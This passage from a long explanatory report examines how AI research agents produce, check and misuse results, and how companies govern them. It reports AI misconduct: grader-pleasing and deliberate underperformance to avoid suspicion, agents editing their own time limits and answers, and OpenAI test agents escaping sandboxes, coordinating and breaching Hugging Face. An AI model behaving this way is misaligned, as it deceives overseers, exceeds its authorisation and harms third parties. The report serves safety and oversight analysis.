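The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In separate tests of coding style, later versions also tended to follow the grader's preference more, while their choices between the preferences of other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. This suggests training made the model more responsive to the grader specifically. Teaching another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests similarly raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

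A research model trained on reviewers' scores might similarly learn to write whatever reviewers reward, such as a clean positive result. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen. It used coding tasks instead of whole studies, and o3 is an old model that normally gets safety training before release.

Højmark and colleagues also cite a case closer to research, from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Luo and colleagues' check for impossibly high scores would not have caught this.

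### Do people do any better?

Human research also seems to contain many false results. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite large replication projects that reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. They also cite a study of 204 computational papers in the journal *Science*, in which researchers asked the authors for their data and code and could reproduce the results of only 26%. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original result was false, since the data may be missing or the second experiment may be flawed, but these rates are not a high standard for an AI system to match.

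The other reply is that newer models make fewer mistakes. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published computational results. No agent scored above 21% on its hardest tasks in 2024, but a model released in late 2025 reached 78%. The benchmark measures skill more than honesty, so Fujimura's runs from October 2026 are more relevant, though there were only five. The research agent used GPT-6.1 Sol. A reviewer running on Claude Opus 5.5 recomputed the results in every first draft and found problems mainly in how the agent had interpreted them. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who mostly used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, found no major scientific error in the part of their swarms' output they had checked.

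A newer model does not fix every failure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could do the engineering and propose sensible hypotheses. But when the evidence went against those hypotheses, the agents struggled to find a new approach or abandon a failing one, and they drifted from their instructions. Experts rejected both papers by an agent using Claude Opus 4.8, and a rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Both models are older than the ones in Fujimura's study, so the two studies' findings may apply to different generations of models.

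None of these studies counts the same kinds of error in human and AI papers on similar questions, which a fair comparison would require. Gaddipati and colleagues' experts, for example, read no human papers, so nobody knows how many unsupported claims they would have found in them.

AI systems could add more false results to the literature even if they make errors less often than people. A system with half the human error rate and ten times the output would produce five times as many false results. Its errors would also be more alike. Human researchers have different bad habits, so one laboratory has a reasonable chance of catching another's mistake. Agent Laboratory's tendency to pick the first four datasets on a list would affect every group that used it, and a replication by the same system could easily repeat the error.

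## Who can check results that arrive faster than people can read them?

A person may need days to find the mistakes in one paper, and a group of agents can write many papers in that time. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into this problem in September 2026. Within weeks they had more results than they could check in months.

### The Purdue experiment

The two researchers gave each swarm a short description of its subject, which ranged from a single topic to a whole field. The agents found most of their reading themselves and could use any software on the machine. In the prompt, the researchers asked for original, correct contributions, told the agents not to stop at a publishable result, and required an agent with no memory of the work to review everything.

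Most runs used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and agents running one company's model checked the work of agents running the other's. The experiment needed one computer and four subscriptions, which together cost $800 a month. At pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

| Field | What it studies | Potential papers | Complete drafts | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
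| Mixed-integer nonlinear programming | Optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers | 22 | 14 | 937 |
| Quantum interior-point methods | Optimisation on quantum computers | 15 | 5 | 567 |
| Molecular thermodynamics | Heat and energy in collections of molecules | 4 | 1 | 49 |
| Transport theory | How substances move and spread | 2 | 1 | 54 |
| Aggregation kinetics | How particles clump together and break apart | 2 | 1 | 59 |
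| Heterogeneous catalysis | Solid catalysts that speed up reactions | 8 laboratory proposals | — | 33 |

Most of the 45 potential papers claim ordinary advances, such as a tighter version of a known bound, but a few claim to disprove published conjectures. Gusev and Bernal Neira checked only part of this material and do not specify how much. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked.

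Agents caught some serious errors before either researcher looked. In one project, they wrote a program that calculates a limit on how good any solution to an optimisation problem can be and backs it with a certificate that a second program can check. They first reported certified limits for 269 of 289 standard test problems. Agents later audited the work and found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. After repairs, only 188 of the original limits passed, and a new run certified 203. No limit turned out to be false, but dozens had lacked a valid justification.

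To estimate the remaining work, Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed that each of the 45 papers and eight proposals would take three working days, which they consider short for a careful check. One person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months. Even at that speed, eight people would have to review full-time to keep up with four weeks of output from one computer.

Gusev and Bernal Neira ran the swarms and judged the results themselves, so their finding of "no major scientific error" is not independent. They specialise in optimisation, the subject of 37 of the 45 papers, and not in the other fields. However, they published the agents' drafts and notes unedited, so anyone can look for errors.

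FARS, a system described by Kong and colleagues, produced papers at a similar rate, writing 100 in 228 hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite another system that extracted about 6,500 candidate problems from mathematics papers and used automated grading to select 77 results. Experts reviewed only 15 of them, and one later turned out to be already known.

### Strain on arXiv and on scientists

Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before peer review. Its volunteer moderators screen submissions for topic and basic standards but do not check whether the results are correct. In September 2026, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, almost double the 20,569 of two years earlier, and they generated nearly 9,000 support tickets. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris,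 2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap limits each person's submissions rather than the total, and few researchers write more than two papers a month. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting, as the science blogger telescoper (2026) points out. The cap may still have slowed growth, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

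The cap limits people who run swarms. Gusev and Bernal Neira would need almost a year to post 45 papers if each submitted two a month. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to the time its volunteers can spare. This is a real drawback, especially for someone with many sound results, but moderators can't identify such people from a submission form.

arXiv has also threatened to suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked model output. CERN Courier (2026) lists the evidence it looks for, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. This should catch authors who didn't read their own paper. It won't catch a polished paper with a wrong result.

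Individual scientists face a smaller version of the same problem. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Google, which led the survey, sells AI to scientists, but the finding that its products create extra checking does not favor them.

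OpenAI's figures come from conversations instead of a survey. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT and found that the scientists asked for a clarification, check or revision after about a third of their requests. They didn't necessarily accept the other answers unread, since they may have checked some outside the chat.

### How many errors do human reviewers catch?

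Peer review misses many errors. In trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts. Training the reviewers helped little.

Several reviewers should do better than one. If each independently catches 30% of the errors, three will catch about 66% (1 − 0.7³). Catching 96% would take nine reviewers, and journals rarely use more than three. Reviewers already spent more than 100 million hours on journal papers in 2020. By one estimate, a machine can generate a conference paper for about two dollars, but an expert needs several hours to review one carefully.

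Human reviewers do have two advantages. They learned their field separately from the system that wrote the paper, so they are less likely to share its blind spots. They also risk their reputations if they approve bad work, though this incentive is weak because most reviews are anonymous.

### Why nine model judges can count as two

Language models can review as fast as other models write, and running more of them costs little. But models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to only about two independent votes.

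A standard formula shows how this can happen. If n judges are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation r, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the judges always err together, then

equivalent number of independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2 independent judges. A panel of 100 such judges would be equivalent to only 2.2. Reducing the correlation helps much more than adding judges. With a correlation of 0.1, nine judges would be equivalent to five independent ones.

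If each reviewer catches 30% of errors, nine independent reviewers would find 96% of them, but a panel equivalent to only two independent reviewers would find about half. The Purdue practice of checking one company's model with another's is therefore sensible, although it reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them.

Models do best at checks that people rarely have time for. An agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published physics papers raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. In another study, automated verifiers caught nearly all planted execution failures when they had the logs, but caught fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. Agents reviewing student projects reliably found technical problems but often missed problems of interpretation.

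AI models used as reviewers also tend to rate their own writing more highly, and an author can manipulate them by hiding instructions in a paper. Novelty checks are limited by the collections they search, and better reasoning won't remove that limit. One tool for mathematical results found nothing whenever the earlier work was outside its collections, so a verdict of "new" means only that the search didn't find the result.

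These measurements apply to particular models, and newer models may do better. Someone has to repeat the tests for each generation before a journal can know how much to rely on it.

### What a proof assistant leaves unchecked

Proof assistants such as Lean avoid shared errors because they apply fixed logical rules, regardless of how convincing an argument looks. They can also check proofs that human referees have been unable to certify, such as a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, on which referees spent years. A formal version, completed in 2014 after more than a decade of work, confirmed the result.

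But Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what the paper claims, and a misleading definition is only one way the two can differ. Suppose a paper claims that a method works for every network of a certain type, but the formal definition of that type contains two conditions that no network can meet at once. The theorem is then true because no network fits the definition, and Lean will accept it, even though it gives an engineer no information about any actual network.

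Mistakes like this are fairly common. A 2026 audit of Lean benchmarks found hundreds of defects, including missing assumptions and conditions that nothing could satisfy. For a 2025 benchmark, models translated problems into Lean. An automated check of whether the translations preserved the problems' meaning rejected most of those that Lean had accepted, and experts then found more errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira had not yet compared their Lean statements with the claims in the drafts.

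This comparison is probably one of the best uses of an expert's time. Outside mathematics, someone also has to check whether the assumptions describe the real system. A valid proof about an ideal gas can still give the wrong answer for a real gas at high pressure.

### What secrecy adds

Companies can make results harder to check by keeping the model, the data or the failed attempts private. The partial result on zeta zeros and the Navier–Stokes proof both came from models that outsiders could not run. Mathematicians can examine the finished proofs, but they can't repeat the runs to learn how often such runs succeed or how much the staff's choices mattered.

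Companies also announce results before outside experts have finished reviewing them. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on September 8, 2026, with a 166-page report, and independent mathematicians were still working through it weeks later. Later that month, OpenAI said the same model had resolved more than 100 other open problems, but the public could not check this claim until the manuscripts came out in October.

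The companies have reasons for secrecy, some better than others. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's public report because it might help rivals speed up, and OpenAI confined its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. For start-ups such as Periodic and Lila, private experimental data is a large part of what investors are paying for. A drug company that publishes a molecule before filing for a patent can lose the right to the patent. These reasons don't give outsiders grounds to believe a claim they can't check, so a company that keeps the evidence private should expect less credit for the result.

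In mathematics, releasing a Lean proof solves much of the problem, because the proof contains all the evidence that the theorem is true. Laboratory results have no equivalent. The A-Lab's critics had to reconstruct its measurements from published graphs, and even the full data would not have replaced making the materials again.

OpenAI also set up a group of mathematicians, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to advise it on how to assess and announce results. OpenAI said the group would also help coordinate the release of the further solutions. This could prevent exaggerated announcements, but advisers can't normally stop a company from publishing, and they don't replace reviewers who choose for themselves what to examine.

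### What is mathematics for, and who gets the credit?

Some mathematicians object to the companies' aims even when the proofs are correct. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They called using mathematical problems as a benchmark for AI "detrimental to the science of mathematics" and to the mathematical community. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but considered a solution valuable mainly for the understanding people gain while finding it.

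A machine-checked proof doesn't resolve this objection, because a company can still prove a theorem, announce the result and move on, leaving mathematicians to interpret millions of lines of code. Gusev and Bernal Neira share the worry about rushed results but don't think the harm comes from aiming AI at famous problems. They argue that anyone with access to the models can do this, so it will happen whether or not the companies stop. That seems right for smaller problems, but the Navier–Stokes run used about 10,000 agents, which very few organisations could pay for.

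Credit for results is also disputed, most visibly between OpenAI and Buckmaster over Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts to Codex. Outsiders can't check this, because only OpenAI has the full records of what its staff and agents saw.

The companies also disagree about whose name belongs on a paper. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans, and journals' rules generally keep AI tools off the list of authors.

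An author's name has traditionally shown who gets credit for a paper and who will answer for its mistakes. Naming Claude helps readers see where the argument came from, but Claude can't be held responsible for an error. A company can correct or withdraw a paper, but its name doesn't identify anyone who understands the proof. Papers would be clearer if they stated separately what produced the result and who answers for it.

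Who can check these results depends on researchers honestly disclosing how they got them, but Gusev and Bernal Neira cite thirteen experiments in which people trusted others less after they admitted using AI. They conclude that institutions should judge a result by the checks done on it and stop penalising authors who explain how they got it. They also want institutions to stop counting papers when hiring and promoting researchers, since a paper can now cost almost nothing to produce.

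### Would the proposed remedies work?

A complete run record would list every prompt, human intervention and attempt, including failed ones. There is good evidence that such records help, because Luo and colleagues' automated auditor needed the code and logs to do better than chance. But the records can be so long that software would have to search them. The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 100 billion words, which would take one person more than 700 years to read without a break. Companies will also resist publishing logs that reveal their methods. They could show the logs to an outside auditor in confidence, as Anthropic did with METR, but readers would then depend on what the company let the auditor publish.

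Independent replication is stronger evidence because it tests the result itself. It works best when a different group uses a different model and writes its own code. This is becoming cheap for computational work, but laboratory replication still requires materials, equipment and staff. Citations are a poor substitute for replication. The first two papers to study OpenAI's Navier–Stokes construction took it as given without checking the proof.

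Random audits are the most practical way to handle thousands of claims. Experts check a random sample, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit when the models change. If they check 30 claims and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 10%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, they would have to check about 300 claims and find no errors.

These figures assume that the experts notice every wrong claim. If they notice only 30%, roughly as in the trials with planted errors, finding no errors in 30 claims is still consistent with almost a third of all claims being wrong. An audit therefore needs much more careful checking than ordinary peer review, including rerunning the code and repeating experiments where possible. It also needs a sample that the producers of the claims didn't choose.

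Some people would also require a named person to answer for each claim. This gives readers someone to contact and discourages authors from posting work they haven't read. But Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a person who can't check a claim provides "a signature rather than a safeguard". Readers can't tell from a signature whether the signer understood the result, and a researcher whose career depends on output has a strong incentive to sign quickly.

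They would instead label each claim as machine-checked, reviewed by agents, audited by sampling or read by a person. The two ideas work well together because a name is more informative when it comes with a statement of what that person checked. Requiring a human reader for every small improvement to a bound would waste scarce attention, but it is reasonable for a drug dose or a bridge design. Under this scheme, most of the Purdue drafts would for now carry the label "reviewed by agents".

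## What harm could an autonomous research system do while it is working?

Reviewers ask whether a result is correct, new and useful. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that these questions don't cover whether anyone should have produced or released it. Harm can come from a user who wants to hurt people, from a system that goes beyond its task, or from a correct result that is dangerous to publish. Each of these needs different safeguards. Turning away suspicious customers won't stop a system from breaking out of its test environment, and a system that stays within its task could still discover how to break widely used encryption.

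### Experiments that changed their own limits

The AI Scientist went beyond its task in small, harmless ways. Its developers let it edit the code for its experiments, which ran in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with a two-hour limit. In one run, it added a command that made the script relaunch itself repeatedly until the script crashed. In another, the experiments took too long, and the system tried to raise the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster.

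*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the developers' account of these runs. The developers found such attempts easy to spot and fix, but wondered how people would oversee a more devious agent. Dharna and colleagues, some of whom helped build the system, conclude that exploiting the research infrastructure may be more efficient for an AI than doing the research honestly.

More time makes an experiment more likely to finish, and the time limit was in code that the system could edit, so extending it didn't require any wish to escape. Developers can prevent this particular problem by enforcing the limit from outside the sandbox, and they can protect scores the same way. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, recalls that it once found where the computer stored the correct answer and changed that answer to make the task easier.

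### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests did much more damage. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, mostly with a very difficult test called ExploitGym. The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access, but they got onto the internet, set up a message board and broke into computers at OpenAI and other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

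METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board over a week and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they got into systems belonging to users of two other services and read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials, inside OpenAI. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

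The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating. But some had read online that the scoring program also checked how an agent reached its answer, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the attack didn't affect their scores.

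OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests, and hacking was part of the task, so the incident doesn't show how often a system doing ordinary research would behave like this. But research shares some of the tests' conditions. An open problem may have no achievable solution, and OpenAI's mathematics model failed on about nine tenths of the problems it received. An agent that never gives up is useful for such work but is also more likely to try something nobody authorised.

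The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated because it recognised that an attack on a real company was outside its task, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Good judgement in most agents may therefore not be enough to prevent harm if some accept another agent's message as permission.

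OpenAI missed several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the security team rebuilt the service hosting the board, which erased the messages, but by July 8 the agents had made a new board. OpenAI discovered the full extent of the activity after another alert on July 19.

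OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have helped, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that the software it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It also found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made in hindsight, but they suggest that fairly ordinary precautions could have prevented much of the harm.

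OpenAI isolated the research model responsible for most of the attack and tightened its sandboxes. It now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In late August, the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

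Better isolation deals with only part of the problem, because OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program used a security flaw to copy the original, and received a high reward. OpenAI is now training its models to stop and report a broken or impossible task. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

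### Biology and chemistry

Dual-use research has both beneficial and harmful uses. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a case in which researchers changed a drug-discovery model designed to avoid toxicity so that it would select for toxicity instead. It generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. Anyone who wanted to use the list would still have had to make the molecules and find out which ones worked.

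An autonomous research system could also help with later steps, such as interpreting failed tests, which have usually required an experienced scientist. Remote laboratories may reduce another barrier, since customers don't need their own equipment. The risk therefore depends on both the information its model can provide and the work the system can get a laboratory to do. Yamada and colleagues list dangerous experiments among the risks of automated research and suggest automated chemistry laboratories as a possible next step for systems like theirs.

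Laboratory work still depends heavily on people and materials. At Ginkgo and Chalmers, for example, staff prepared the solutions and did some of the handling. Someone could notice a dangerous request at any of these steps, and suppliers can refuse to provide the materials.

| Safeguard | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | A laboratory or supplier confirms who is ordering and for what purpose | A customer with good credentials may still have bad intentions |
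| DNA order screening | A supplier compares the order with sequences known to be dangerous | It protects only where suppliers use it, and may miss unfamiliar hazards |
| Restricted protocols | Robots run only procedures that staff have approved | It also blocks some useful new experiments |
| Physical interlocks | Equipment stops or stays locked when conditions are unsafe | It prevents accidents better than deliberate misuse |
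| Human approval | A qualified person reviews hazardous steps before they run | The reviewer may miss the danger or approve too quickly |

A person who carries out one step of a plan may not know what the step is for. In an early safety test, GPT-4 needed a hired worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Dharna and colleagues note that researchers had suggested hiring someone and passed the messages along, but GPT-4 came up with the lie. A technician could similarly be misled about the purpose of an experiment, so the person who approves hazardous work should see the whole plan.

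Restricting what an AI system can do also prevents accidents that nobody thought to forbid. Dharna and colleagues describe an AI controller for a tokamak, a fusion machine that uses magnets to confine extremely hot gas. The controller kept the gas stable, but partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. A human engineer would have known not to use those coils, but nobody had given the controller that rule. The physicists were afraid the machine would eventually break, so the researchers removed the coils from the controller's options and retrained it. It still kept the gas stable.

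The Chalmers and Ginkgo projects give a limited picture of how laboratories apply these safeguards. At Chalmers, people reviewed every plan for safety. At Ginkgo, staff wrote the protocols, but the validation program tested whether a plate was feasible, not whether it was safe. Both projects involved fairly low-risk biology, so they are weak evidence of how commercial remote laboratories handle riskier orders. A survey of those laboratories would be much more useful.

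### The reported request to pause cryptography research

Sometimes a system does what its developers want and produces a dangerous result. On December 2, 2026, US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. A day later, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also reportedly wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

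*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause this work, but says it is unclear whether all of them did. On December 8, the NSA disputed the reports, saying it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new US standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Their statement did not mention a pause.

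The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. This is more cautious than Anthropic's treatment of HAWK, which it described publicly in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) when no production system was at risk.

The government's descriptions of the danger differed. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in one notice, while a joint statement with two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if an attack is possible but needs more research or a lot of computing power. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken the encryption but think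 they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argues against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports keeping dangerous details private while experts assess them and prepare a response, but opposes stopping the search for weaknesses. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived many attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. If legitimate researchers stop looking, an adversary may find the weakness first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

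Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her view that others could do the same. The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been developed. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. A pause would help most if rivals were far behind and the people who run vulnerable systems used the extra time to replace their encryption. If rivals were only a few months behind, a pause would mostly leave defenders with less warning.

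OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems to the new encryption by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Many other organisations will probably take longer. Telling those organisations to move without publishing the attack gives them much of the benefit of the discovery, provided the companies can keep the details secure. The Hugging Face incident, in which agents obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, is a reason to doubt that they always can.

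### Should safeguards come before autonomy?

In *Risks of AI Scientists*, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should put safeguards ahead of greater autonomy. A research agent's model may get a fact wrong, its plan may overlook a long-term risk, and its tools can turn either mistake into a real action. Tang and colleagues propose oversight of the people who build and use these systems, training that makes agents follow human intentions, and closer attention to how agents' actions affect their surroundings.

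The Hugging Face incident supports their case, since OpenAI had effective safeguards but left them out of its riskiest tests. OpenAI says adding them afterwards required substantial engineering and delayed its most advanced research at "significant cost". However, OpenAI's restrictions on Astra showed that a company can confine one model without stopping most of its other research.

Delaying useful research also does harm. A treatment that arrives a year later helps fewer patients, and a weakness in encryption stays open to attackers for longer if the research that would find it is delayed. How much a safeguard delays the final benefit depends on how long the other steps take. An extra week of safety review would hardly matter for a drug that needs ten years of trials, but it could matter a lot during an epidemic.

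Requiring approval for every step can make an agent far less productive. A task of 100 three-minute steps would take 5 hours without approvals, but 30 hours if the agent had to wait 15 minutes for a person to approve each step.

| Steps that need approval | Working time | Waiting time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 hours | 0 | 5 hours |
| 5 of 100 | 5 hours | 1.25 hours | 6.25 hours |
| All 100 | 5 hours | 25 hours | 30 hours |

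Approving every step makes the task take six times as long, while approving only the five most hazardous steps makes it take 25% longer. Having fewer requests also gives the reviewer a better chance of reading each one properly. The relative delay can be even smaller in a laboratory, where fifteen minutes of review adds about 1% to a 20-hour experiment, as long as someone is available when the request arrives. Software can monitor the remaining steps without making the agent wait.

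It is hard to decide which steps are hazardous. Gusev and Bernal Neira want people to stay involved where a result could do serious or irreversible harm, including in biology, chemistry and computer security. They see no reason to hold agents back in mathematics and similar fields, where they think a correct result does little harm. This seems a sensible way to divide most research, but the December discoveries were weaknesses in mathematics. Gusev and Bernal Neira also list quantum algorithms among the fields that suit large, open runs, and some of those algorithms could break current encryption.

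The subject of a project is therefore only a rough guide to its risk. A company can decide in advance which laboratory procedures need approval because it knows what the materials and machines can do, but it often can't know what a mathematical search will find. For such searches, checking results before release is more practical than approving every step, but the check has to happen before the system can send results outside the company. It also has to cover messages between agents, since the agents in OpenAI's tests shared dangerous findings with one another long before any person read them.

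## Which rules and outside checks apply to companies that automate research?

Companies that automate research mostly follow rules they have written themselves. AI laws generally apply once a company puts a model on the market, but a company can automate its own research with a model that no customer uses. California's law covers some of that internal work, and New York's will from January 2027. In robotic laboratories, older laws on chemicals and workplace safety matter more than any AI law.

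### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary policy, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The policy includes a threshold for automated AI research, which the company can reach in either of two ways. The first is if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is if progress accelerates dramatically, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI helped much. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

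The doubling refers to the rate of progress, not to researchers' productivity. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined improvement of 9 times. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18.

Anthropic has revised the definition of the threshold twice since February 2026. The July revision excludes a case in which AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace of progress stays the same because ideas or computing have become scarcer. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this has been hard to define.

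On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share offering prospectus that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On November 9, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because an expected doubling is enough to meet it.

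Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof, because benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after that research is done. But outsiders can't assess the forecast, because Anthropic didn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them. Its past pace was already close to the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report imply a factor of 1.97. Crossing the threshold doesn't necessarily mean there is danger, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low.

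### What Anthropic has to do now

The threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company's original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

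The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the research threshold, its own plans are:

- ambitious research on protecting its systems against the best-funded attackers
- complete logs of critical AI development work, which AI searches for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models
- systematic tests of how Claude behaves, including studies of its internal workings
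- an internal team that finds more ways around Claude's safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- public risk reports on all of this, with external review

Anthropic has already met a version of the fourth goal. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed, in October and three months early, an automated system for testing its safeguards against biological weapons.

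Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a hostile state nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic warns that by this stage AI may have done much of the research behind that argument, so the developer would have to consider whether its models had manipulated the evidence.

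Anthropic commits to delaying its work only if it has a clear lead and good evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with similar models can make a convincing safety case and it has not yet matched them. Neither situation seems likely to arise soon, because OpenAI is so close and most companies' evidence is private. Anthropic can still pause for other reasons. On November 30 it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause in releases does not by itself stop a company from using its models for research.

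Anthropic's policy covers unreleased models, which is one of its strengths. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, and the report must include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

The rule on external review is less clear. Review is compulsory when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. In November, however, the company based its decision on future models and its general pace, so the rule, read literally, might not apply to the next report if no existing model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's plans, listed above, include a review anyway. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they need the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees also have no financial stake. The chief executive and the officer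 in charge of the policy normally make the final decision on whether to go ahead.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

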